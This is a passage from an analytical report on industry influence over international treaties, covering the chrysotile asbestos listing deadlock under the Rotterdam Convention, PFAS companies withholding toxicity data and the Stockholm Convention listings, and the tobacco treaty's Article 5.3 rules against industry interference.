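Kazan-Allen (2006), in *Chronological Record of Chrysotile Debate at the Conference of the Parties*, gives a fuller account from notes taken in the room. Kazan-Allen campaigns against asbestos, but her list of objectors matches the Bulletin's. She records that Yue ruled the requests for information on substitutes out of order because the treaty does not require a safer substitute before a listing. Canada returned to its opening argument, saying "we have a politically-based point", and made no claim at that moment about chrysotile's effects on human health.

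After a long debate, the governments agreed by consensus that the process had been correct. Their decision recorded that chrysotile met the treaty's requirements for listing, but they still could not agree to list it. Kyrgyzstan, with Russia's support, complained that the wording gave the committee's recommendation too much weight and reduced the COP's powers. The complaint was partly right. From then on, a government that asked for more evidence was asking for something the COP had already decided it did not need.

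### The 2008 and 2011 meetings

When the COP next met, in October 2008, its chair proposed postponing the decision. India, Mexico, Pakistan and the Philippines accepted, while the European Union and more than two dozen other governments wanted to list chrysotile at once, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 28 October 2008* (2008). Canada, which had led the opposition in 2006, declined to state its position. Lists of the 2008 objectors differ, perhaps partly because governments that accepted a delay were counted as opponents of listing. International Ban Asbestos Secretariat's *International Toxics Convention Wrecked* names India, Mexico, Pakistan, the Philippines, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Ukraine and Vietnam. LaDou and colleagues name Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Vietnam, Russia and Zimbabwe.

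The accounts of 2011 also conflict, but the differences are easier to resolve. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 20–24 June 2011* (2011) names seven governments that opposed listing on Tuesday 21 June: India, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Russia, Ukraine, Vietnam and Zimbabwe. The International Ban Asbestos Secretariat's *Canada, A Pariah State* counts only five objectors that day, out of 143 parties. Both are probably right. Russia attended as an observer, and Zimbabwe had been an observer in 2006. If Zimbabwe still was one in 2011, five of the seven governments were parties.

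On the Wednesday India said it could support listing in the "spirit of consensus", and Canada, which had been silent until then, opposed listing. The next day the co-chair of the negotiating group named the objectors as Canada, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Ukraine and Vietnam. A United Nations spokesman named the same five on the Friday, Nebehay reported for Reuters. The law firm Worthington & Caron is therefore wrong to describe Canada as the only objector that year.

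The Rotterdam Convention Alliance's *Canada, A Pariah State* (2011) accused Canada of objecting just as a consensus for listing was emerging. The Bulletin's account partly supports this accusation. Some opponents had responded well to a Swiss proposal to gather information on reducing risks after a listing, when an exporting country that had not spoken before said it could never join a consensus. But India's talks with the other opponents had produced no agreement, and two of them, Kyrgyzstan and Vietnam, had not joined the negotiating group. Canada blocked the listing, but it is not known whether the other opponents would have accepted it otherwise.

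The objectors gave different reasons. Ukraine and Kazakhstan cited a lack of scientific data. Kyrgyzstan and Russia said that the treaty required new notifications of national bans. Canada at first gave no reason, then said that it had promoted the safe and controlled use of chrysotile for over 30 years. In an informal meeting on the Thursday, opponents also worried that a listing would damage chrysotile's image or amount to a "stealth ban", according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 23 June 2011* (2011). The Chrysotile Institute said that the health risks were too low to measure, although its president had told reporters the year before that chrysotile carried a potential risk.

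Some delegates proposed an international scientific conference on chrysotile before the review committee's next meeting, and opponents of the listing asked for a written legal opinion on why the committee could not reconsider a chemical in light of new information. Supporters of the listing refused to reopen the matter because the committee's recommendation was final. Reopening it would have given opponents another delay and a way to undo the 2006 agreement.

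### From Canada's withdrawal to the 2025 meeting

In September 2012 Quebec elected a new government, which cancelled a C$58 million loan to expand one of the province's two remaining asbestos mines. Both mines closed, as Ruff (2017) recounts in *How Canada Changed from Exporting Asbestos to Banning Asbestos*. Canada then said it no longer had a reason to block the listing.

The parties still did not reach consensus after Canada withdrew its opposition. At the 2013 COP, India, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Russia, Ukraine, Vietnam and Zimbabwe objected to listing chrysotile, according to Worthington & Caron. India had rejoined the opponents, and Russia, which mined about half of the world's asbestos, now took part as a full party. The Russian delegation disputed the evidence that chrysotile is hazardous and attacked WHO's view that countries should stop using it.

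Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Zimbabwe, India and Syria objected to listing chrysotile in 2017, Chemistry World reported. The International Chrysotile Association, an industry body, welcomed the result and argued that chrysotile is less dusty than other asbestos and leaves the body more easily. Twelve African countries responded to the deadlock by proposing that a three-quarters majority be enough to list a chemical. In 2011, African governments had already called for voting, while India and China defended consensus.

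By 2023 a few governments were blocking the listing of several chemicals, including chrysotile. After six more listings failed that year, supporters of listing proposed a new annex for such chemicals. The treaty's consent procedure would apply to them, but only in countries that ratified the change. South Africa had already suggested a separate, voluntary annex in 2011. Cuba, Colombia and Venezuela feared then that it might violate the spirit of the treaty, and the Chrysotile Institute said it would weaken the treaty.

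Adding the annex required three quarters of the votes, and the proposal fell narrowly short, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 28 April* (2025). If 120 governments had voted, for example, 31 could have defeated it. That is many more than have ever objected openly to chrysotile, so governments with no asbestos interests must also have voted against the annex. Some probably wanted to protect other chemicals or keep their own power to block a listing. The annex would have had a limited effect even if adopted, because an exporter such as Russia could have declined to ratify it.

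The Bulletin does not name the six parties that objected to listing chrysotile in 2025. At that meeting Kazakhstan, an asbestos exporter that had objected in 2011, 2013 and 2017, proposed that the COP remove from its agenda any item still unresolved after three ordinary meetings. It withdrew the proposal after a debate.

Under Kazakhstan's rule, chrysotile would have left the agenda in 2011. The rule would also have affected other chemicals, including carbosulfan, a pesticide that it would have dropped before 2025. Governments failed to agree on carbosulfan at four meetings in a row (Rotterdam Convention, 2025, draft report), then listed it in 2025 with the support of every party. The rule would also have given governments that opposed a listing more reason to delay, because holding out for three meetings could have ended the discussion.

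### Whether doubt still mattered

After 2006, objectors could block the listing without raising doubt about the science. Canada gave no scientific reason for its objection in 2006, but the objection had the same legal force as Ukraine's demand for evidence. In 2008 Madhumita Dutta, a delegate for the campaign groups, told the COP that even the governments opposing the listing had not disagreed with the science (Dutta, 2008, *Intervention at Plenary Session of COP4*). If she was right, scientific doubt played no part in the decision at that meeting.

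Governments also changed sides without citing new evidence. India said it briefly supported listing in 2011 out of a wish for consensus, and Canada cited the closing of the mines when it withdrew its opposition. Peru opposed listing in 2006 and supported it in 2008. These changes are consistent with trade and diplomacy deciding the governments' positions, although a government's stated reason may not be its only one.

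Voting would very probably have changed the result. In 2011, the five parties still opposed to listing chrysotile made up less than 4% of the membership. Under the three-quarters rule that African countries later proposed, the listing would have passed unless many of the governments that had stayed silent voted against it. Even if all industry-funded research had stopped in 2006, any one of the five could still have blocked the listing.

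Objecting governments did not need a scientific argument to block the listing, but some kept sponsoring scientific work to support their objections. India's ministry commissioned its study, and Russia's helped to organise the Kiev conference. The 2011 meeting suggests that having a scientific argument helped them. When Canada objected without explanation, Kenya and the African Group demanded one in open session. The Bulletin reported that Canada's eventual answer left many delegates "dumbstruck". Ukraine and Kazakhstan had cited a lack of data, and Australia responded by proposing talks between governments that wanted information and those that had it. Supporters of listing also spent part of the meeting answering the scientific objection, even though the COP had settled the point five years earlier.

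Doubt may have mattered more at home, where governments had to defend their vetoes to voters. Ruff, who campaigned against the Quebec industry, argues that the industry drew its strength from controlling the scientific message. She writes that most people in Quebec did not understand the scientific evidence on chrysotile, so the industry could easily create confusion and doubt. Quebec's own health experts began to contradict the industry publicly in 2008, and in 2009 fifteen of them published a statement in the province's largest newspaper. All sixteen of the province's public health directors later warned against the mine loan. Medical associations and newspaper editorial writers turned against the industry before the 2012 election, which brought in the government that cancelled the loan.

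Ruff has an interest in giving the campaign much of the credit, and the mines were already weak. One had been through bankruptcy and needed public money to expand. But if she is even partly right, the industry's research helped keep Canada's veto in place for years by making the veto respectable in Quebec. Russia had no comparable public argument. According to the critic of the Uralasbest project, no Russian scientist or scientific organisation openly opposed the government's promotion of chrysotile in 2013.

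## PFAS producers and the Stockholm Convention, 1970 to 2026

DuPont and 3M, the American companies that made most of the early fluorinated chemicals known as PFAS, left some of their most important findings unpublished, whereas asbestos producers paid for decades of published research on chrysotile. Governments began to nominate PFAS under the Stockholm Convention in 2005. Each review took only four or five years, and no single government could veto the result. The longer delay came before the nominations, when regulators and independent scientists did not know what the companies knew.

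PFAS (per- and polyfluoroalkyl substances) are synthetic chemicals with fluorine atoms bonded to a chain of carbon atoms. The carbon-fluorine bond is among the strongest in chemistry, so PFAS withstand heat, repel oil and water, and hardly break down in nature or in the body. There are about 4,730 commercial PFAS, according to *Guideline levels for PFOA and PFOS in drinking water* (Cordner, De La Rosa and colleagues, 2019). The two best known are PFOS, an ingredient of Scotchgard fabric protector and of firefighting foams, and PFOA, which DuPont used to make the non-stick coating Teflon. 3M announced in 2000 that it would stop making PFOS, and in 2006 eight companies agreed to phase out PFOA in the United States by 2015.

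### What the companies knew

Robert Bilott, a lawyer who sued DuPont over PFOA pollution, obtained internal company documents through the courts. For *The Devil they Knew*, Gaber, Bero and Woodruff (2023) read all 39 documents in an archive of this material, dating from 1961 to 2006, and checked each one for six tactics that researchers had identified in tobacco and other industries. They also searched a medical database to find when the same facts became public. The search returned 595 papers on PFAS toxicity up to 2002, only 66 of them from before 1980.

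In 1961 a DuPont toxicologist reported that low doses of materials used with Teflon enlarged the livers of rats and advised handling them "with extreme care". By 1970 the company's laboratory had found PFOA "highly toxic when inhaled and moderately toxic when ingested". In 1979 the laboratory gave two dogs a single dose of a PFOA salt, and both died two days later.

Around 1980 the companies asked exposed workers about their pregnancies. Two of eight babies born to DuPont workers had birth defects that affected the eyes. A 3M study also found eye changes in the fetuses of exposed rats. DuPont moved women away from the chemical, which it called C8, but in April 1981 it prepared this answer for employees: "We know of no evidence of birth defects caused by C-8 at DuPont." DuPont let the women return in 1982, after a second rat study gave less worrying results, according to *Pediatric effects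 of forever chemicals may last for a long time* (Grandjean, 2026).

Eight births are too few to prove that PFOA caused the defects. If 3% of babies normally have a serious birth defect, about one in 45 groups of eight would include two or more by chance. But the resemblance to the defects in the rats was a good reason for a larger study, and scientists outside the companies could not ask for one because they had not heard about the births.

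Gaber and colleagues write that the companies knew of the toxicity forty years before the public health community did. The forty years run from evidence of poisoning in animals in 1970 to findings of disease in people in 2011. Some of the evidence became public sooner. In 1980, 3M's medical director published a paper on fluorochemicals in workers' blood, and from the 1980s journals carried animal studies showing liver damage and tumours. The researchers' other estimate, that the industry had evidence of harm at least 21 years before the public did, is easier to defend.

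They conclude that the companies relied more on "the production of silence" than on manufactured doubt. They found no sign in the archive that the companies had paid for favourable research, although 39 documents cannot rule this out. Grandjean describes an article by 3M scientists on workers' health that comes closer to manufactured doubt. The article used selected and edited results from four of the tables in a longer draft, omitted the statistics that show whether chance could explain them, and reached entirely different conclusions from the draft. In a 2018 letter to the journal, Grandjean suggested that this might be scientific dishonesty. A 3M author replied without admitting an error, and the journal has not retracted the article, which scientists and regulators have cited more than 300 times.

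Withholding results also made it easier to reassure the public. In 2006 a DuPont vice president urged the EPA to announce that "there are no human health effects known to be caused by PFOA". Little was known partly because DuPont had not published its findings. In 2004 the EPA had taken action against the company for failing to report evidence of risk that American law required it to disclose. DuPont settled for about $16 million, at a time when PFOA was bringing in roughly $1 billion a year.

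### How secrecy became honest uncertainty

In 1978, 3M tested PFOA on monkeys for 90 days. All the monkeys on the highest dose died, as did three of the four on the next highest. The chemical damaged their bone marrow, spleens and lymph nodes, which are parts of the immune system. A review article summarised some of the findings in 1980, but Frank Gilliland, who studied 3M's workers, noted in a 1992 thesis that nobody had reported a follow-up.

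Much later, Grandjean and colleagues found that a doubling of PFOS and PFOA in children's blood was associated with a drop of half or more in their antibodies after vaccination. In 2016, 38 years after the monkey study, the US National Toxicology Program judged both chemicals to be "presumed" hazards to the human immune system. A toxicologist who said in 1990 that this effect was unproven would have described the published evidence correctly, and could have said so without any commercial motive.

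The scientific gaps had other causes too. Until the late 1970s, chemists could not reliably measure these compounds in blood or tissue at the levels found in the environment. Until at least 1990, researchers could not buy the radioactively labelled PFOA they needed to trace it through the body. But 3M could have narrowed one important gap in 1993, when it had preliminary evidence that PFOS passed into goats' milk. Its staff wrote that the same was likely in women. According to Grandjean, 3M apparently neither published the result nor went on to test human milk.

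Official limits for PFOA in drinking water fell as knowledge of the chemical grew. West Virginia's first guideline, in 2002, was 150,000 nanograms per litre. In 2017 New Jersey recommended a limit of 14. But regulators sometimes disagreed even when they had the same data. Cordner and colleagues show that the EPA and Vermont used the same animal study and the same acceptable daily dose, 20 nanograms per kilogram of body weight. Both assumed that water supplies a fifth of a person's exposure, which leaves 4 nanograms per kilogram for water. The EPA divided this by the 0.054 litres per kilogram that a breastfeeding woman drinks each day and set its limit at 70 nanograms per litre. Vermont divided it by the 0.175 litres per kilogram that an infant drinks and got 20.

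Most of the evidence on PFOA and human disease came from a lawsuit. Under a settlement, DuPont paid for scientists to study 69,000 people who had drunk contaminated water in the Ohio Valley. The scientists linked PFOA to high cholesterol, ulcerative colitis, thyroid disease, testicular cancer, kidney cancer and high blood pressure in pregnancy. In 2016 the Stockholm Convention's review committee agreed that there were probable links to the same six conditions and that PFOA warranted global action. Without the settlement, the committee would have had much less human evidence, and some members might reasonably have asked to wait.

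### PFOS and the exemptions nobody used

The Stockholm Convention's *Perfluorooctane sulfonate proposal* (2005) records that Sweden nominated PFOS that year, together with 96 substances that might break down into it. 3M had announced five years earlier that it would stop making PFOS. In 2009 the COP listed PFOS, its salts and a related raw material in Annex B, which restricts chemicals without eliminating them. The COP allowed many uses to continue, some as "specific exemptions" with a time limit and others as "acceptable purposes" without one.

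Several of the exemptions turned out to be unnecessary. By 2015 no government was still registered to use PFOS in carpets, clothing, upholstery, packaging or coatings, so the COP closed those exemptions to new users, according to a treaty text published by the UK government (2024). In 2018 the committee recommended ending more uses because safer alternatives were available, the Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported.

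The COP largely agreed the following year. The only acceptable purpose it kept was the use of sulfluramid, a pesticide that degrades into PFOS, in bait for leaf-cutting ants. It also kept time-limited exemptions for metal plating in closed systems and for firefighting foam. China had wanted foam to be allowed without a time limit, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 29 April* (2019).

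### PFOA and the European Union's consultants

The European Union nominated PFOA in 2015 and agreed to draft the committee's evaluation, but hired a consultancy, BiPRO, to write it. By 2017 the committee had accepted that PFOA was harmful, and BiPRO's new draft dealt with control measures and exemptions. Governments and observers had eight weeks that spring to comment on it, according to the Stockholm Convention's *Comments on the draft risk management evaluation on PFOA* (2017).

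That October HEAL, an alliance of health and environment groups, and 18 other organisations complained to the European Commission that BiPRO had a conflict of interest (HEAL 2017). BiPRO's clients included 3M, the materials company Saint-Gobain and Cefic, the European chemical industry's trade association. The draft proposed 11 exemptions, eight of which might have had no time limit. FluoroCouncil, a trade association of fluorochemical producers, had asked for one that would allow companies to ship intermediate chemicals to another site for reprocessing. Daikin, a Japanese producer, had asked for another that would allow the use of a PFOA-related chemical in making pharmaceuticals. According to the groups, BiPRO denied even the appearance of a conflict.

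The groups showed that BiPRO had worked for such companies and that its draft adopted industry requests, but not that any client had influenced the text. EU officials might have written much the same list, since most of it followed an EU regulation published that June. The draft's departures from that regulation are better evidence for the complaint. The groups counted three exemptions that were looser than in EU law, though their own comparison shows an expiry date removed from only two, for semiconductor equipment and medical devices. Daikin's exemption was not in EU law at all. The groups also objected that the draft did not name the medical devices or protective textiles that supposedly needed PFOA, which would have made it hard to check whether a substitute existed.

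The committee and the COP rejected or narrowed several of the proposals. The final list leaves out the exemption for shipping intermediates. The EU's negotiating position (Official Journal of the European Union, 2019) supported an exemption for making semiconductors in general, with ten years for refurbishment parts. The COP exempted only two steps in chip production, photolithography and etching. In a later letter, HEAL (2019) and other groups accepted that the treaty listing was stricter than the EU's own regulation.

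Daikin's exemption stayed in place and can run until 2036. It covers a chemical used to make another compound, which the drug company AstraZeneca used to make porous particles for delivering medicines. AstraZeneca said the process posed no risk to its workers. HEAL and its partners replied that the company had no monitoring data to support this and that patients could use dry powder inhalers instead. The COP invited governments that registered for the exemption to report by December 2025 on why they needed it, and the committee has since asked for comments on a draft report about the exemption.

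### Producers who wanted fewer exemptions

In 2019 some governments asked the COP for exemptions that the producers' association opposed. The EU wanted to keep using PFOA to make membranes for medical textiles. The committee had rejected a broader version of this request because approved alternatives were already in use and nobody had identified a product that needed PFOA. Health Care Without Harm Europe's *Civil Society condemns the EU's conduct in undermining an otherwise effective worldwide* (2019), a joint statement by environmental groups, records that fluorochemical industry representatives "repeatedly opposed" the EU's request and others.

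European Commission officials defended the request in a statement quoted in C&I's *Fluorochemicals under fire* (2019). They said the committee had turned down the exemption for lack of detailed information, and that the COP had accepted a narrower version than the one the committee assessed. The lack of information was only part of the committee's reasoning, since it had also found working alternatives.

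On the day the COP adopted the listing, Iran asked for two more exemptions, for making certain electrical cables and car parts. Norway and Ghana complained about a "tendency" to make such requests at the COP, where nobody could review them properly. After a short break for private talks, the COP accepted a narrower version of Iran's request. FluoroCouncil told delegates that manufacturers no longer used PFOA to make the products the exemptions covered. This was probably true of its own members, but producers elsewhere may still have used PFOA.

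FluoroCouncil's position made commercial sense. The main producers had replaced PFOA with alternatives, which each company often made only for its own use, so an exemption would mainly have helped competitors that had not switched. DuPont had supported controls on CFCs in similar circumstances. American hospitals that bought PFOA-free medical products made a related argument to the committee in 2018, that an exemption would penalise the companies that had worked to switch.

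The association still resisted rules that threatened its members' new products. In 2015 it objected to an EU proposal to limit traces of PFOA in products to 2 parts per billion, saying this would amount to a ban on the replacements. Companies also told EU regulators that no standard European test existed. HEAL and its partners reported both arguments. There was indeed no official test, but the proposal had described methods that could measure 2 parts per billion, so the lack of one was a weak reason to think that nobody could enforce the lower limit. The EU settled on 25 parts per billion.

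### PFHxS and the long-chain PFCAs

In 2017 Norway nominated PFHxS, another fluorinated chemical, which companies used in firefighting foam and metal plating. Stringer (2018) reported that Sara Brosché of IPEN, an international network of environmental groups, complained that the industry had replaced PFOS with "another bad chemical". In October 2019 the committee recommended eliminating PFHxS without exemptions, according to IISD, and the COP listed it on those terms in 2022. The listing threatened little business, at least in Britain. The *De Minimis Assessment* (2023) by Defra, the British environment department, put the total cost to companies of the resulting rules at about £40,000.

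The long-chain PFCAs, which have 9 to 21 carbon atoms, are close relatives of PFOA. Canada nominated them in 2021, and the committee agreed the next year that they warranted global action. Defra then asked for British comments on the draft evaluation of control measures. Its *Summary of responses and government response* (2023) describes the only reply, from AGC Chemicals Europe, a producer of fluorinated chemicals.

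AGC did not dispute that the chemicals were harmful. It explained that traces of them can form when manufacturers break down PTFE, the plastic in Teflon, into fine powders. It wanted an exemption for transporting the powders before removing the traces, and another for any powder with traces below an agreed threshold. AGC added that, as far as it understood, the plastic encapsulates the traces, so they are unlikely to leach out. The committee would need test results to rely on this, even though a producer may well know more about it than a regulator.

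The COP listed the long-chain PFCAs in 2025, as one of three listings that together carried more exemptions than the committee had recommended. AGC then commented on which substances the listing covered. According to the UK government, one registry number on the treaty secretariat's draft list can describe both long-chain PFCAs and different fluorinated compounds, and AGC proposed adding an explanation to a footnote. A company can avoid controls through a narrow definition as well as an exemption, but a footnote that separates unrelated chemicals may be correct.

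### From "is it harmful?" to "which uses are essential?"

Independent scientists can check the evidence when a company denies that a chemical is toxic, but the evidence for an exemption often concerns the company's own products and suppliers, such as whether a substitute works in a particular machine. Even the companies may not have this information. SEMI, a trade association for the semiconductor industry, told the European Commission that it had reconsidered the draft PFOA exemptions after studying its members' equipment and supply chains more closely.

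The burden of proof also shifted between the committee and the COP. Missing information counted against the exemption for medical membranes in the committee, but the EU obtained a version of it at the COP. Governments that wanted PFOA listed before the meeting ended had a reason to accept a few weakly supported exemptions, because refusing them could have put the listing at risk.

Firefighting foam shows how a temporary exemption can last longer than planned. In 2019 the COP allowed PFOA foam to remain in installed systems but banned its use in training. By 2025 at the latest, governments had to restrict its use to sites that could contain all releases. Environmental groups argued that fluorine-free foams already passed the standard performance tests and that Heathrow Airport had switched to them in 2012. In 2025 the COP approved South Korea's request to keep using PFOA and PFOS foams in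 installed systems until June 2030, according to CIRS, a consultancy on chemical regulation. Replacing foam in existing equipment takes time and money, and a government can ask for an extension without questioning the science.

A government can also ask for an exemption after a chemical is listed. The COP listed UV-328, a plastics additive that is not a PFAS, in 2023. Two years later it reopened the listing to allow the additive in water sealant tape and adhesives for aircraft, according to a notice from the South African government. Aircraft makers have trouble tracing their suppliers' chemicals, so they may not have known about this use during the review. But reopening a listing weakens the incentive to give the committee information on time.

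### Where the time went

Short-chain chlorinated paraffins, which many industries used, took more than twice as long to list as any of the four PFAS.

| Chemical | Nominated | Listed | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| PFOS | 2005 | 2009 | 4 |
| Short-chain chlorinated paraffins | 2006 | 2017 | 11 |
| PFOA | 2015 | 2019 | 4 |
| PFHxS | 2017 | 2022 | 5 |
| Long-chain PFCAs | 2021 | 2025 | 4 |

In February 2016 the committee sought comments on PFOA and the paraffins in the same round (Stockholm Convention, *Call for information and follow-up to the eleventh meeting*). PFOA had reached the risk profile stage a year after its nomination, while the paraffins were only one stage further on after a decade. The leading producers had stopped making PFOS and PFOA, or were phasing them out, when governments nominated the chemicals, which probably made those reviews easier.

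DuPont found in 1970 that PFOA was toxic, but the chemical was not listed until 2019, and the treaty review took only four of those years. The companies cannot be responsible for all of the remaining delay, because governments did not adopt the Stockholm Convention until 2001 and might not have acted on the early findings even if they had seen them. But the documents show that DuPont and 3M kept specific evidence out of the scientific literature, including evidence of the birth defects, and that other researchers had to rediscover some of the same hazards.

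There is much less evidence linking producers to delays during the reviews. The committee completed its main evaluation of PFOA in 2017 and an addendum on exemptions in 2018. Industry requests contributed to that extra work, but that stage exists to examine such requests. PFHxS waited longer mainly because the COP was not due to meet until May 2021, and the COVID-19 pandemic then pushed the decision into 2022.

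At the 2019 COP, Russia tried to change the standard of evidence for future reviews. It proposed amending the treaty's listing procedure and writing a guideline on when the committee could act as a precaution, including how to judge a chemical's persistence without sound data on how fast it breaks down. The International Council of Chemical Associations, an industry body, supported a guideline, particularly on social and economic factors. IPEN warned that the proposal would delay new listings. Most of the governments that spoke opposed it, and the COP suspended the discussion without delaying its decision on PFOA.

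Governments made the late requests for PFOA exemptions in 2019. Companies may have asked them to, but the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's account of the debate does not identify any that did, and the one producers' association it mentions opposed the exemptions.

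## The rules treaties adopted against industry influence, 2000 to 2026

Companies have no vote at treaty meetings, but they can influence them through consultants, research institutes or governments. Tobacco companies used all three, and the evidence in their files led to the strictest international rules against industry influence. In the summer of 1999, Gro Harlem Brundtland, the director-general of WHO, learned from an internal report that the companies had tried to block health policies and cut funding for tobacco control within the United Nations. She announced an inquiry that October.

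### The WHO inquiry and its 58 recommendations

Thomas Zeltner, the head of Switzerland's public health office, led the four-member committee for the World Health Organization (WHO) inquiry. Eight researchers, six of them part-time, spent the first half of 2000 searching company websites and two document depositories, in Minneapolis and in Guildford, England. They found more than 700 relevant documents and interviewed about a dozen people. The committee said the search was not exhaustive. The inquiry concentrated on WHO and its cancer agency, IARC, because other United Nations agencies had shown no interest in taking part.

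The fungicide review and the second-hand smoke study were two of the inquiry's six case studies. Another concerned Paul Dietrich, who publicly criticised WHO's priorities while appearing to be independent. Company files contained his bills to the cigarette company BAT, and he sat on a committee of WHO's regional office for the Americas. Before a 1992 world tobacco conference in Buenos Aires, Dietrich wrote to BAT that a televised child vaccination campaign would keep the press focused on a different health priority. Other memos proposed training journalists to take over the press conferences. The television programme went ahead, but Dietrich denied any industry involvement, and the regional office denied that he had taken part. The inquiry found little evidence of how much of the rest of the plan the companies carried out.

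The committee found it "reasonable to believe" that the companies had caused significant harm, though it acknowledged that some of their campaigns had failed.

WHO's own rules had made the companies' work easier. The committee understood WHO's two pages of conflict-of-interest requirements to cover employees and consultants, but not temporary advisers or members of expert committees. Gaston Vettorazzi attended the 1993 pesticide meeting as a temporary adviser with tobacco industry funding, so it is not clear that any rule required him to disclose it.

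Many of the 58 recommendations dealt with such people. The committee wanted WHO to vet candidates before appointing them, to refuse anyone with a current or recent tobacco tie unless that person's contribution was essential, and to be able to dismiss those who hid one. Former WHO employees would have to wait two years before contacting the organization on a tobacco company's behalf. In response to specific failures, the committee also recommended that standard-setting bodies keep minutes, which the pesticide panel had not done, and that IARC consider withholding results until the full report was ready, to prevent a repeat of the 1998 press campaign.

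The World Health Organization's *Tobacco control* (2001), a progress report to member governments, shows that WHO had acted on some of the inquiry's suggestions by April 2001. Experts, consultants and advisers now had to sign a declaration of interests before their appointment. WHO also asked governments whether they had adequate ways to reveal ties between their own delegates and tobacco companies. The report does not mention the two-year rule, the minutes or a new review of the pesticide standards. IARC evaluated second-hand smoke in 2002, as the inquiry had suggested.

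A declaration form works against hidden payments but does not reveal unpublished data. In 1993 it would have forced Vettorazzi to name his sponsor or give a false answer that WHO could later have punished. But a DuPont scientist in the 1980s could have honestly declared his or her link to the company and still said nothing about the birth defects among workers' babies. Gilmore and colleagues add that disclosure does not remove the bias and may increase it, and that companies avoid the rules by paying through third parties.

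### Article 5.3 and its guidelines

In 2003 governments adopted the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control, which commits its members to measures such as tobacco taxes, health warnings and advertising bans. The convention has no list of substances and no review committee, but it matters here because Article 5.3 addresses industry influence. Under Article 5.3, which the WHO FCTC Secretariat's *Implementation of measures to prevent and reduce tobacco consumption* (2025) quotes in full, governments that set and implement health policies on tobacco "shall act" to keep the industry's "commercial and other vested interests" from influencing those policies, in line with their national law.

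The words "set and implement" apply the duty to enforcing a law as well as drafting it. "Shall act" makes the duty legally binding on governments, but the article requires nothing of the companies themselves. The phrase "other vested interests" is broad enough to include a growers' association or a research institute that a company pays. The reference to national law lets a government do less where its constitution or lobbying rules protect access to officials.

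In 2008 the treaty's COP adopted guidelines to help governments meet this duty. They start from the principle that there is "a fundamental and irreconcilable conflict" between the industry's interests and public health. Under the guidelines, governments should be open about their dealings with the industry and require it to be open with them. They should not offer incentives to companies whose products are lethal.

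Eight recommendations follow. Governments should:

1. Teach officials and the public about the harm of tobacco and about industry interference.
2. Meet the industry only when regulation strictly requires it, and do so openly.
3. Reject partnerships and voluntary agreements. Britain's 1972 agreement with the companies produced packet advice such as "leave a long stub", and health warnings became compulsory there only in 1991.
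4. Prevent conflicts of interest among officials. This includes keeping industry employees off delegations to the COP.
5. Require accurate information from companies, for example on production, revenue and lobbying.
6. Expose and, where possible, regulate their "socially responsible" activities. Gilmore and colleagues report that the companies ran programmes against youth smoking in order to fight regulation, and that these either had no effect on smoking or increased it.
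7. Give the industry no preferential treatment.
8. Treat a state-owned tobacco company like any other.

A government that followed all eight recommendations would block direct forms of influence, such as a company scientist on an advisory committee or a voluntary code that takes the place of a law. It would still depend on companies for their internal research, because the fifth recommendation mainly concerns their business and political activities. The rules are also weaker outside health ministries. According to Gilmore and colleagues, the industry approaches politicians and officials in other ministries, who know little about Article 5.3 and may have conflicting duties, such as promoting exports.

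### The November 2025 conference

The tobacco treaty's COP met in Geneva from 17 to 22 November 2025, with more than 1,600 people registered. Gan Quan of Vital Strategies, a public health organisation, said in *‘Unprecedented Levels of Industry Interference’ Stalls Decisions on New Tobacco Products* (Sassmannshausen, 2025) that interference had reached an unprecedented level and that the make-up of the national delegations was "a bit out of control". The charge is serious because the guidelines tell governments not to appoint industry employees as delegates. But the article names no delegate with industry ties and gives no number, so the charge remains one experienced observer's opinion.

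The evidence of company involvement before the treaty meeting is better. Tobacco Tactics' *Interference around COP 11 & MOP 4* reports that the Honduran foreign ministry invited BAT, Philip Morris International and the latter's local subsidiary to a meeting "with the aim of coordinating the country's position". Tobacco Tactics is a monitoring site run by the University of Bath, where Gilmore also works. The ministry announced the meeting on its own website and said it would receive the private sector's contributions by 20 September. This announcement met the guidelines' demand for openness, but it is hard to see why regulating tobacco would strictly require a government to plan its negotiating position with cigarette makers. Even a Honduran delegation made up entirely of civil servants could still have presented the companies' views at the treaty meeting.

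Brazil's tobacco organisations travelled to Geneva with a group of sympathetic members of parliament but could not get into the sessions. They met Brazil's ambassador several times instead, and one organisation said it would defend the sector "behind the scenes" if it had to. Their access to the ambassador evidently did not give them control of the Brazilian delegation, which proposed that governments take additional measures against nicotine addiction, including from new products such as e-cigarettes.

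Saint Kitts and Nevis proposed a competing draft that Sassmannshausen describes as closer to the industry's arguments. The industry calls e-cigarettes and similar products "harm reduction" because smokers can switch to them. The country had proposed a working group on harm reduction at the previous COP, and a campaign called Smoke Free Sweden reprinted that proposal in a 2025 report. Tobacco Tactics found that four of the report's authors had financial links to the tobacco industry. This shows that people with industry ties liked the proposal, but not that they helped write it.

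After many hours of debate, the parties could not reach consensus on either draft. They postponed the item to their next meeting, in Armenia in 2027, along with rules on the contents of tobacco products and the disclosure of those contents, according to the Council of the European Union's *WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control (FCTC)* (2025). The disclosure rules could have addressed the weakness in the guidelines, because they concern information about the product itself. The parties also learned that too few governments had volunteered for a scheme to review one another's compliance with the treaty.

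Industry pressure may have contributed to the deadlock, but governments also disagree about e-cigarettes for other reasons. Some want to keep them available to smokers trying to quit, and others are more concerned about teenagers who have never smoked. Governments would have to weigh these concerns against each other even if the companies had no stake in the decision.

### Declarations and observers in the chemicals treaties

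The Rotterdam and Stockholm conventions have no equivalent of Article 5.3. Governments nominate the members of both review committees, and each treaty's COP appoints them. At their first meetings, in 2004 and 2005, the COPs adopted rules requiring members to declare business, financial and other interests that could call their objectivity into question. A declared interest does not automatically disqualify a member. Disputes about declared interests go to governments, because they nominate the members and make up the COP that appoints them.

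Industry bodies can attend as observers under both treaties. Any qualified organisation that asks to attend may do so unless at least a third of the parties present object. Observers can speak and comment on drafts but cannot vote. Admitting industry has some advantages. Environmental groups could answer AstraZeneca's case for a PFOA exemption, for example, and the fluorochemical producers' association spoke against some exemptions that governments wanted.

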